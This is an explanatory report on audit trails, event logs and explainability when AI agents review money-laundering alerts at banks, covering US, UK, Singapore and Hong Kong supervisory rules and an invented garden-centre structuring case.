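# Audit trails and explainability when AI agents investigate money-laundering alerts

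## How banks investigate alerts and what an AI agent changes

Money launderers pass criminal proceeds through ordinary-looking transactions until the source is hard to trace. Banks in most countries must monitor customers' accounts for signs of laundering and report what they suspect. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 imposes this duty, and banks meet it mainly through two kinds of report, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual. A bank files a currency transaction report when one person's cash deposits or cash withdrawals total more than $10,000 in a business day. This report is routine and implies no suspicion. A suspicious activity report (SAR), called a suspicious transaction report in Singapore and Hong Kong, is confidential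 and covers suspected criminal activity. US institutions filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million SARs in 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026).

Monitoring systems flag unusual-looking activity. Each flag is an alert, and someone has to find out whether it has an innocent explanation. The banking technology company FIS (2026), citing a 2023 figure from Datos Insights, puts the industry's false-positive rate at 90 to 95 percent. Most alerts are therefore closed without a SAR, and a bank may have to explain a closure long afterward.

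### From alert to disposition

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the chapter on suspicious activity in the manual that US examiners share, describes how banks handle alerts. The FFIEC is the council in which US banking supervisors agree on examination standards. Some monitoring systems apply fixed filters, and the manual's examples include cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and series of small cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Other systems compare an account with its own history or with similar customers. Alerts also come from employees and police inquiries.

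An analyst then makes a first review, or Level 1. Many lawful events can trigger alerts, and the FFIEC manual gives a house sale, an inheritance and a gift as examples. If the analyst finds such an explanation, they close the alert. Otherwise it goes to Level 2, where an investigator examines the customer more broadly, using identity documents, account history, counterparties, device and login data, and earlier alerts. The financial firm OnePay, explaining why it built its own agent, describes an investigator pulling records from dozens of sources, comparing the transactions with known laundering patterns, searching public sources and then writing a long narrative under time pressure.

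The findings usually go to a person or committee with authority to decide on a SAR. The bank must file one for transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no lawful purpose that it can find. It does not have to prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job. The reviewer records the alert's disposition (closed, escalated or reported) and the reason for it in a case note. However, FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that administers the BSA, said in a joint statement with the banking supervisors that the Act does not require a note when a bank decides not to file.

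A bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a SAR, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when a review gives the bank reason for suspicion, not when the alert is raised. With human analysts, that can be days or weeks after the alert. An agent that finishes its review in seconds could start the period on the day of the alert, so it is worth recording when the agent reached its conclusion.

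### Who checks the file afterwards

Other people may open the file later. Quality assurance staff reread closed alerts to check whether the analysts followed procedure. They normally work from samples because there are too many files to read them all. In a 2025 discussion paper, *How agentic AI can improve anti-money laundering investigations*, EY's Canadian practice suggests that an AI system could instead scan every file and pass selected ones to a person. Internal audit, which is independent of the investigators, tests whether the whole process works.

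Examiners from the banking supervisor review the bank's work last. Under the FFIEC procedures, they should follow an alert through the entire process and sample the bank's decisions to file or not to file, taking its audit findings into account. They also discuss unusual transactions with management and ask whether the account officer knows the customer. That discussion is harder when an agent closed the alert alone, because the agent retains nothing about the case except what software stored at the time. Asking the model again produces new text, which may not match what happened.

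### What an agent is, and the two records it leaves

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that generates text in response to text. On its own it cannot look up a bank account. An agent is a language model that other software has connected to databases and search services, and it works in a loop:

1. The software sends the model its instructions, the alert and a list of the tools it may use.
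2. The model generates a request in a fixed format, for example for all cash deposits to one account between two dates.
3. The software runs the query and hands the answer back to the model as more text.
4. The model generates another request, or a conclusion.

A tool call is one request together with its answer. The model chooses each call based on what earlier calls returned, so two alerts of the same type can lead to different searches, whereas an ordinary script would pull the same records every time. In TechRadar's *We've removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption*, Frederic Laurent, deputy chief information officer of the British bank Starling, described the step from generative to agentic AI as one from thinking to doing. He was talking about a customer assistant that sets up savings plans. In an alert investigation, the "doing" is mostly looking up information, unless the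 agent can also close the alert.

An AI agent's investigation can leave two records. The first is an event log, in which software records and timestamps each prompt, tool call, result and human action as it happens. This log does not depend on the model's account of its work. The second is the model's stated reasoning, the text that explains its steps or conclusion. The case note usually draws on this text.

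The case note and the log can disagree. A note might read "no adverse news found" and look complete, while the log shows that the news search failed or that the agent misspelled the company's name. The log can show that a certain deposit was among the results returned to the model, but not whether that deposit affected the conclusion. Reviewers need both records, because the log doesn't give the agent's reasons and the note's explanation can't be checked without the log. Companies tend to use "audit trail" for either record or for both, so it is worth asking which they mean.

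### Two deployments reported in October 2026

Starling has deployed an agent that takes an alert from the bank's monitoring systems, investigates it, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The details come from The Paypers (2026), a trade news site, rather than a Starling document. The agent is part of the bank's core banking engine, so it reads transactions and account history directly, without waiting for other systems. Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, said she expects financial crime compliance to depend on agents built this way rather than on larger teams of analysts.

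Starling has not disclosed how much people review the agent's decisions. Nor has it published alert volumes, a false-positive rate or investigation times from before the deployment, so there is no baseline for the 17 seconds. It is unclear whether "decision" includes reporting a customer to the National Crime Agency, which receives SARs in the United Kingdom, or only closing and escalating alerts. The Paypers writes that the bank owns the model, but also that it is not publicly known whether the agent runs on a third party's language model or an in-house one. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the answer matters because an outside supplier might hold some of the records.

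The missing volumes would also interest an examiner because of Starling's history with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. In 2024 the FCA fined the bank £28,959,426 for weak sanctions screening and repeated breaches of a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers, according to the regulator's statement. One finding, as reported by The Paypers, was that the bank had no management information on how many sanctions alerts it had or how they were trending. Starling may have the figures it hasn't published, but the regulator has asked it about this sort of figure before.

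FIS took the other route. In May 2026 it announced an agent with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and on 15 October it opened sales to any bank in the United States. The agent uses Claude and runs in FIS's private cloud. FIS says that every output is a recommendation and that no case can close without an analyst's explicit confirmation. It also says that each statement links to the record, document or cheque image behind it, and that the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. Amalgamated Bank, a New York bank that helped design the agent, is now deploying it. The May announcement also named BMO as one of the first banks to work with the agent, but the October release does not mention BMO.

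FIS projects that the product will cut the time spent on Level 1 review by more than 90 percent, Level 2 investigation by about 98 percent and writing SAR narratives by more than 80 percent. Amalgamated estimated these savings by comparing its current workflow with the agent's expected capabilities. The Paypers (2026), in its report on the launch, notes that nobody measured them in live use. In late November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still described the 98 percent figure as the two companies' projection.

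The largest figure, 98 percent, warrants caution. FIS itself cites an estimate that analysts spend 40 to 60 percent of their investigation time assembling data. If that is right, an agent that only assembled data would save at most 60 percent of the time. To save 98 percent, the agent would also have to do most of the analysis and writing. A three-hour case would then take less than four minutes, and if that includes the analyst's confirmation, the analyst may open little of the evidence before confirming.

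Other companies report or promise smaller time savings. EY puts the saving at just over half, or more than two hours a case, for an assistant that summarises the file, answers an investigator's questions about the transactions and drafts the narrative. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Genpact, a services company, expects its product to cut handling time by up to 80 percent; like FIS's, the product requires an analyst's approval (The Paypers, *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*). All of these figures come from companies with an interest in them.

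### The garden centre

An invented case shows what an agent's closure looks like up close. A garden centre in the United States makes nine cash deposits in twelve business days. Each is under $10,000 and together they come to $81,400, a little over $9,000 apiece on average. In the same weeks a year earlier the business paid in $76,900, so the total has risen by about 6 percent. Two of the deposits, of $8,900 and $9,300, are made on one day at different branches. The monitoring system raises an alert, and the agent makes six tool calls:

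1. The customer profile, for the type of business and the cash the bank expects from it.
2. Thirteen months of transactions. Twelve months would stop just short of the same weeks in the previous year.
3. Prior alerts on the customer, with their dispositions.
4. Counterparties, meaning the people and firms that pay the garden centre or receive money from it.
5. A news search on the business.
6. The bank's own policy on alerts of this type.

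The agent then closes the alert as seasonal trade. In a design like the one FIS describes, the agent would only recommend closure, and an analyst would have to confirm it.

The amounts raise a question because of the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. Congress set up the reporting regime in 1970 and the threshold has not changed since, although Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that Treasury officials may take steps to raise it. People who want to avoid a report may break a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. FinCEN defines structuring as conducting cash transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, for the purpose of evading the report. The purpose makes it unlawful regardless of where the cash came from, so a shop with honest takings can commit the offence.

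Deposits just under the $10,000 threshold are thus a reason to investigate, and the FFIEC manual warns banks that a filter set only at that amount will miss common forms of structuring. But such deposits are not proof, and FinCEN and the supervisors stated in October 2025 that transactions near the threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. The garden centre's deposits could have an innocent explanation. Its cash averages about $6,800 per business day, and a shop that banks its takings most days, perhaps because its insurer limits the cash it may keep overnight, would make deposits of roughly this size. But takings vary, and a garden centre in its busy season should have some very good weekends, so it is slightly suspicious that none of the nine deposits is above $10,000.

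The two deposits on one day add up to $18,200. For cash reporting, the bank must count all the cash a person deposits in a business day, so it must file a report for that day whatever happens to the alert. The deposits are ambiguous evidence of intent, because using two branches doesn't avoid the report, but someone who believed that each branch counts separately might try it.

FIS says its agent can, for example, tell a seasonal spike in cash from deposits deliberately kept just under the reporting threshold. The garden centre fits both descriptions. Last year's total helps explain how much cash came in, but not why it came in deposits of about $9,000. A reviewer would want last year's individual deposits to answer that. If some were above $10,000, the smaller deposits are new and "seasonal trade" does not account for them. If they were also around $9,000, the pattern is old and could be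 either the shop's routine or longer-running structuring. The agent received those deposits from its second tool call, but a case note that gives only "seasonal trade" as its reason does not show whether the agent compared them with this year's.

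## What US bank examiners can ask to see

US law may not require the bank to record even the two-word reason in the garden centre case note, but an examiner who opens the file can still ask why the bank closed the alert. How much the bank has to produce depends on the kind of document the request is based on. Statutes and regulations bind the bank. Guidance describes what supervisors regard as sound practice, and a bank can depart from it without breaking the law. Examination manuals and frameworks are instructions for examiners, though banks read them closely to find out what the next examination will cover.

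Examiners may look at far more than the records banks are required to create. Under section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code, an examiner of a national bank may examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If an AI agent's event log exists, the examiner can ask for it, even if no rule required the bank to keep it.

### The October 2025 answer on decisions not to file

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the federal supervisors of banks and credit unions answered four questions about SARs in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). In the last answer, the agencies state that there is no requirement or expectation under the BSA or its regulations for a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR. FinCEN had encouraged such documentation in 2006 but never required it.

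If a bank writes a note anyway, the agencies say that a short statement will suffice in most cases, though the bank may want to explain more in a complex investigation. The note need not go beyond what the bank's own policies, procedures and controls require. For the garden centre, if the agent's findings support it, the note might read: "Cash up 6 percent on the same weeks last year; deposits then were of similar size; no adverse news." This includes the comparison with last year that "seasonal trade" leaves out.

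Once a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), FinCEN's regulation requires it to keep the report and its supporting documents, and to give those documents to FinCEN or the bank's supervisor on request. Records of an AI agent's tool calls would therefore fall under that rule only if the investigation ended in a SAR. Nobody knows the outcome at the first tool call, so the software has to record every investigation as if it might end in a SAR.

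### What the programme rules leave in place

The agencies state that their answers do not alter existing requirements. The main requirement is to run an anti-money-laundering programme. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposes this duty on them in section 21.21 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The programme must be written, approved by the board and "reasonably designed" to assure and monitor compliance with the BSA. It must include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. FinCEN proposed a rewrite of its own programme rules in July 2024, so a bank should check the wording in force before relying on a particular phrase.

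Independent testing partly substitutes for a documentation rule, because testers need records to examine. They can question a human analyst but not an agent, so if the agent leaves neither a reason nor a log, they can only reinvestigate the alert. That would show whether the disposition was right, but not whether the agent followed the bank's procedure or was right by luck. A small bank could argue that reinvestigating a sample is enough, and with a few hundred alerts a year it may be. A bank whose agent closes tens of thousands would learn its error rate this way, but very little about what caused the errors.

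In their first answer, on deposits near $10,000, FinCEN and the supervisors add that a bank's programme should be designed to detect and report structuring. Closing the garden centre's alert may be proper, but an agent that closed every such alert as seasonal trade would be evidence of a badly designed programme. An examiner could see that pattern only across many closures, so it is useful to store the reason for each one in a form that staff can search and count.

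The FFIEC manual also focuses on process, telling examiners to assess how a bank makes SAR decisions rather than argue over individual ones. If the bank followed its own procedures, examiners should not criticise it for failing to file unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. To benefit from this, the bank has to show that it followed them. For example, if its policy requires a check of earlier alerts before any closure, the third tool call in the garden-centre case proves that the agent made the check, whereas a sentence in the case note would not.

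The manual has also long advised banks to document each decision not to file and the specific reason for it. That advice is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 answer. The answer should prevail because it is newer and the federal banking supervisors responsible for the manual signed it.

Smaller banks may see fewer examination procedures. On 1 January 2026, the OCC stopped requiring its examiners to carry out activities at community banks beyond those required by statute or regulation (OCC, *Examinations*, 2025). Federal law still requires supervisors to review a bank's anti-money-laundering procedures at each examination, so that review continues, though perhaps with a smaller sample of alerts.

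### Alerts that close before anyone considers a SAR

The agencies' October 2025 answer is about decisions not to file a SAR. A Level 1 analyst who closes an alert after finding an ordinary explanation has arguably made a different decision, that the activity needs no further investigation. The case never reaches the person with authority over SARs. Read narrowly, the answer does not cover this kind of closure.

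The broader reading seems more convincing. An alert closed at Level 1 also ends without a SAR, and it would be strange to require a note for each easy case when banks don't have to explain the hard ones. The agencies also tie the amount of documentation to the activity under review and don't mention the level of review.

Even the narrow reading does not create a duty to write a note for each alert. It only removes the assurance that no such duty exists. Under either reading, the bank's own policy matters most. If the policy requires a reason and supporting evidence for every closure, an examiner can hold the bank to it.

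Banks may need to revise policies written for human analysts before an agent takes over the work. A policy that requires "the analyst" to record a reason is unclear when no analyst took part. An agent may also complete Level 1 and Level 2 in a single run, with no handover between them, so the bank has to define when a closure becomes a decision not to file.

### Model-risk guidance stops short of agents

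Until April 2026, banks could also look for documentation standards in the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. Model risk is the danger of loss or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The guidance covered how banks should develop, validate and document models, and a 2021 statement explained how the same principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

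On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and rescinded the 2021 statement. The OCC's version is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve calls the same guidance SR 26-2, according to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

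The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rely on such theories. In the garden-centre case, a filter that flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 would not be a model. A monitoring system that uses statistics to compare the shop with similar customers probably would be. The guidance doesn't cover the agent in either case, so a bank may have model documents for the software that raised the alert but no equivalent standard for the agent that closed it.

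This changes little in law. The OCC says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. It expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In practice, banks lost a shared idea of which documents to show an examiner. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, banks still have to control their agents, and the April guidance leaves them to work out suitable controls from their existing risk management.

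The agencies also said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Steptoe's outline of the regulatory background, dated 16 November, doesn't mention one, but the outline is short and could have left it out. A request for information would invite comments but not change what banks must do.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

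The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for examining how banks use artificial intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, under an executive order published on 2 October, and it covers ordinary language models as well as anything more advanced. The OCC (2026) says in the framework that AI helped prepare the text and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. FIS describes roughly the same arrangement for its agent.

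The OCC's framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. In *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the language is largely permissive, with many statements of what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

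Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate risk category. An examiner who finds that an agent closes alerts badly would therefore raise it as a compliance problem under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which already governs alert review. Errors in handling anti-money-laundering alerts may breach the Act whether a person or an AI agent made them, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The firm adds that departing from the framework is not alone grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to correct.

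The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars, and two of the components appear twice. The right-hand column below gives examples for an agent that reviews alerts, which are not in the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The alert types the agent may close, the data it may read and the cases it must pass to a person |
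| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The agent's risk tier and the bank's reasons for choosing it |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Analysts' approvals and rejections; a list of the systems the agent can reach |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The responsible executive's name; monthly figures for closures and for closures later reversed |
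| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Results of a test in which the bank switched the agent off and sent its alerts to analysts |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | The event log for a sample of alerts; test results; audit reports |

The purpose document is only one component, but it deserves particular care because the other records are hard to interpret without it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is meant to do and not to do, who may start it, what data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must step in. An examiner can compare that document with the event log to check whether the agent stayed within its authority. Suppose the bank allowed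 its agent to close seasonal alerts only when no two deposits fell on the same day. Closing the alert on the garden centre's same-day deposits of $8,900 and $9,300 would then breach the bank's own limits, even if the shop's trade was honest.

The framework also restores some of the model-risk principles that the April guidance had left unavailable for agents, and banks may adapt them to systems whose outputs vary from run to run. Validating an agent once before launch may not be enough, since changing the model, prompt or supplier can alter its behaviour. An examiner could therefore ask which version was running on the day the garden centre's alert closed, and what tests the bank had run on that version.

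### Which tier the garden-centre agent belongs in

Examiners may place a use of AI in one of four illustrative risk tiers to decide how closely to look at it. Steptoe lists seven factors: decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from). There is no formula for combining them and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

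Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that a human controls and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy and possible customer or financial impact. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives some of the OCC's examples: real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers are in Tier 2.

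In the first case, the garden-centre agent only advises, and an analyst must confirm each closure. The agent reads thirteen months of a customer's transactions and the customer's earlier alerts, which rules out Tier 4. The closest example is AI-assisted underwriting, where software also assesses a file and a person decides, and this suggests Tier 2. A wrong closure could harm other people, such as victims of the crime behind the money, and the bank itself if it fails to file a SAR it owed. A bank might argue for Tier 3 because closing an alert does the customer no harm, but that argument is weaker if examiners consider compliance impact, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in the National Law Review, says they may do.

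If the agent closes the alert alone, the data and the possible error are the same, but no one reviews the agent's conclusion before it becomes the disposition. The closest comparison is real-time credit decisions, which are in Tier 1. The comparison is imperfect because a refused loan affects the applicant immediately, whereas a money-laundering alert usually concerns transactions that have already gone through, and the bank can reopen the alert. However, reopening it does not recover money that has since left the account or the time investigators have lost.

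The tier applies to the use as a whole, though, so a single closure is a poor basis for choosing it. A human analyst who misunderstands structuring will mishandle the alerts on one desk, but an agent with the same weakness could repeat the error on every similar alert in the bank. Tier 1 therefore seems right for an agent that closes alerts of all types on its own. Tier 2 would be defensible if the bank let the agent close only a few low-risk types and had people recheck a sample within days.

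The adviser's lower tier also depends on whether the analyst actually reviews anything. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches a system and can intervene. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, either person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to stop the action, and clicking an approval button may not count. Greenberg Traurig adds that high volumes of approvals can undermine oversight. An analyst who confirms 200 closures in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, including the time it takes to open the file.

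An examiner can test whether the agent is only advising analysts or is in effect making the decisions by checking records of how long each case was open, which evidence the analyst viewed, and how often the analyst rejected the recommendation. A rejection rate close to zero may mean that the agent is very good or that the analysts have stopped checking its recommendations. A bank could find out which by adding test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the analysts catch. If they catch few, the examiner has good reason to treat the agent as the one making the decisions.

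### Records that allow someone to reconstruct an action

The framework's documentation and auditability component comes closest to addressing what records an agent should keep. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions among the considerations for banks. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to record inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. This is the firm's recommendation, not an official requirement, but it is a sensible reading of what reconstruction would require.

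For the garden centre, these records would show what the agent's six tool calls returned, which version of the bank's policy it read, and who confirmed the closure, if anyone did. If the bank uses an outside supplier, some of these records may be stored on the supplier's systems, but the OCC still holds the bank accountable.

"Significant" is open to interpretation. A closed alert about a garden centre is minor at the time but becomes significant if the police arrest the owner two years later, when it is too late to start recording. Since nobody can identify the important closures in advance, a bank that wants to be able to reconstruct them has to log every closure.

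Explainability, one of the seven tiering factors, is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that meets the bank's legal obligations. Legal 500's example is the notice a lender sends when it refuses credit. When a bank closes an alert, the customer receives no notice, so the comparable test is whether the rationale shows that the bank had no reason to suspect structuring. A rationale that said only "seasonal trade" would be weak.

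In October 2025 the OCC put its name to an answer under which a brief note will usually do, and thirteen months later it asked examiners to think about reconstruction. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different records. The answer concerns the explanation in the case note, while reconstruction depends on the event log, which software produces without taking any of an analyst's time. A complete log makes a one-line note much easier to defend.

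Deleting an agent's log, or never creating one, would mainly deprive the bank of evidence in cases where the agent had done its work properly. A bank's lawyers may object that a complete log gives the examiner more to criticise, which is partly true. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it has "reason to suspect", and a log could show that the agent retrieved last year's deposits, that they were all well above $10,000, and that it closed the alert anyway. But the deposits are in the bank's transaction records whether or not the log exists, so an examiner could find them without it.

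### Banks with a state charter

The OCC's framework covers only some of the banks that use such agents. The OCC supervises FNBO, a national bank whose agents research alerts. New York's Department of Financial Services and the FDIC supervise Amalgamated Bank, which has a New York charter and is deploying the FIS agent. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, so the FDIC's examiners had no equivalent at the time.

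In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking regulators, published an AI supervisory framework that gives state examiners a risk-based approach to banks' use of AI, as Steptoe reports. A supplier that sells the same agent to state-chartered and national banks may therefore face examiners who use different guides. Both kinds of bank must still run a compliance programme, test it independently and report suspicious activity, so a badly closed alert would raise the same legal question at Amalgamated as at FNBO.

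## What FATF, the FCA, MAS and the HKMA say about explaining AI decisions

Supervisors outside the United States often ask banks to "explain" their AI but seldom define the word. Four bodies largely determine what a bank in London, Singapore or Hong Kong should be ready to explain. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards behind national money-laundering laws. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises British banks' money-laundering controls, while the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervise banks in those cities.

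### Explaining the model and explaining the decision

A supervisor who asks for an explanation may want to know how the agent works in general: what the bank uses it for, which data and tools it can access, how the bank tested it and where it tends to go wrong. The supervisor may instead ask why the agent closed a particular alert.

A fixed rule explains both how a system works and why it raised a particular alert. For example, a filter might flag every cash deposit between $7,000 and $10,000. An agent has no such rule, so although its engineers can describe its instructions and tools, nobody can work out from that description why it closed the garden centre's alert as seasonal trade.

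Test results don't explain individual decisions. Suppose experienced investigators recheck 500 of the agent's closures and agree with 480 of them, or 96 percent. If the agent closes 20,000 alerts a year, the bank should expect investigators to dispute about 800. The test can't show whether the garden centre is one of them. A convincing explanation of the garden centre's closure, in turn, wouldn't show whether the agent closes every such alert the same way.

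Most of what the four bodies have written about AI concerns general explanations of how a system works, which a board needs when deciding whether to use the agent. An auditor sampling closed alerts, or an examiner asking about one customer, needs to know why a particular alert was closed. The duty to explain that comes mainly from older money-laundering rules that don't mention AI.

### FATF writes for governments

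FATF is an intergovernmental body that issues 40 Recommendations. Governments agree to put these into national law, and FATF sends assessors to check whether they have. It has no authority over banks, so a bank meets FATF's standards through the rules of the country where it operates.

FATF's main publication on this subject is *Opportunities and Challenges of New Technologies for AML/CFT* (2021), which covers technology for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism. It is advisory, even for governments. FATF treats poor explainability as an obstacle to adoption because a supervisor can't easily judge whether a tool meets a bank's legal duties if the bank can't show how the tool reaches its results. FATF also favours combining software with human experts, partly because it expects the combination to be easier to audit. The report predates agents built on language models,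 so it offers no guidance on recording tool calls or letting an agent close an alert.

The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) says that FATF has encouraged innovative technology that can make controls more effective and proportionate. It also describes an international consensus that AI should be explainable, comply with the law and produce measurable results. The HKMA does not attribute this consensus to a FATF document, so a bank shouldn't cite it as a FATF requirement.

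Two of FATF's older Recommendations are more relevant to the garden centre than the 2021 report. Under Recommendation 10, banks should examine the background and purpose of unusual patterns of transactions that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose. Under Recommendation 11, countries should require banks to keep the results of any analysis, and FATF gives the example of an inquiry into the background and purpose of complex, unusually large transactions. An agent's investigation of nine cash deposits is close to that example. But because the Recommendation refers to results, a bank could argue that keeping its written findings is enough, without the prompts and tool calls that led to them.

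### The FCA relies on rules it already has

The FCA has no separate rules for AI, and in September 2025 it said that it did not plan to introduce any and would rely on its existing framework. That framework includes the senior managers regime, which makes a named person accountable to the regulator for each important area of a bank. For an agent that closes alerts, that person is usually the money laundering reporting officer. The FCA can ask this officer what the agent does and why the bank trusts it, and it would be a poor answer to say that the supplier understands it.

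The House of Commons Treasury Committee found the FCA's approach too passive. In January 2026 it asked the regulator to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they are responsible for. That month the FCA also opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI may change retail financial services. Guidance on senior managers would directly affect the reporting officer, so a UK bank should check what the FCA has published since, even though neither initiative was about clearing alerts.

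The FCA's *Financial Crime Guide* deals more directly with transaction monitoring, and the FCA expanded its material on the subject in November 2024. The guide consists largely of questions and examples of good and poor practice. It is not binding, so a bank may meet its legal duties in another way.

The FCA's examples of good practice include a firm that understands the capabilities and limitations of its automated monitoring system, which calls for a general explanation of how the system works. Its examples of poor practice include staff who accept a customer's explanation for unusual transactions at face value. The FCA was writing about people, but an agent can make the same mistake. If an agent sees a garden centre in its busy season and settles on "seasonal trade" without comparing the deposits, it has done less than those staff, because it came up with the explanation itself and the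 customer never offered one.

The binding rules are in the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. A bank that adopts new technology must assess the money-laundering risks it may create, before and during its introduction, and reduce them if necessary. The regulations also require a bank to examine the background and purpose of unusual patterns of transactions as far as reasonably possible. They don't specify what an agent's record of that examination should contain, so a bank such as Starling, whose agent issues a decision within 17 seconds, must decide this itself and be ready to defend its choice to the FCA.

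### MAS has final guidelines and a later start date

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. They are therefore not specific to money laundering.

MAS is introducing the Guidelines in two stages, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over the life of a system and the staff and technology needed to run it. Testing and human oversight fall in the later stage. A bank that starts using an agent in 2027 would have to list it and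 assess its risks about a year before MAS expects the full set of controls, but it should still keep event logs from the first day.

MAS does not treat a breach of its guidelines as an offence, but it may consider poor observance when it assesses an institution's risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *From principles to practice*, called the draft non-binding but thought MAS would increasingly look at AI governance in routine inspections.

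The Guidelines first require a bank to explain what AI it has. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), each institution needs an inventory that lists each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable. It must also assess the risk of each use, considering how much harm poor performance could do and how much autonomy the system has, and apply stricter controls where the risk is higher. MAS's examples of high-impact uses are credit decisions and insurance underwriting.

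A basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough for low-risk uses. MAS's examples include proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes. An agent that only drafts case notes also summarises documents, but a basic policy would not be enough for it because an error could have material consequences, even though a person makes the final decision. If the draft omitted the garden centre's two same-day deposits, an analyst relying on it could close an alert that should have led to a suspicious transaction report.

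Before a bank decides to use a third party's AI agent, MAS expects it to consider the model's transparency and explainability, and the bank's own contingency plans for unexpected behaviour. According to The Business Times, the bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if it can't bring the risk within the limits its board has set.

MAS's November 2025 draft shows how it was thinking about explainability, but banks should take their obligations from the final October 2026 text, which replaced it. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft would have had a bank decide how much explainability each use needed based on the risk of that use. The bank would also have documented the system's development well enough for an independent reviewer to understand it and potentially replicate the system and its results. Most of this concerns the model, so a reviewer might rebuild the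 garden-centre agent perfectly and still not know why it closed this alert in May, particularly if its searches vary between runs.

### What the Singapore toolkits add

MAS also published an AI Risk Management Toolkit on 20 March 2026, with a handbook on putting the then-proposed Guidelines into practice. The MindForge consortium, a group of 24 financial firms and other organisations working with MAS, developed it. The handbook has 17 "considerations", each with suggested practices, and covers agents as well as older kinds of AI. A bank can choose the practices that suit its use and need not adopt any. The law firm Rajah & Tann, in *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, reported that MAS would form a working group to develop, among other things, frameworks for managing the risks of agents.

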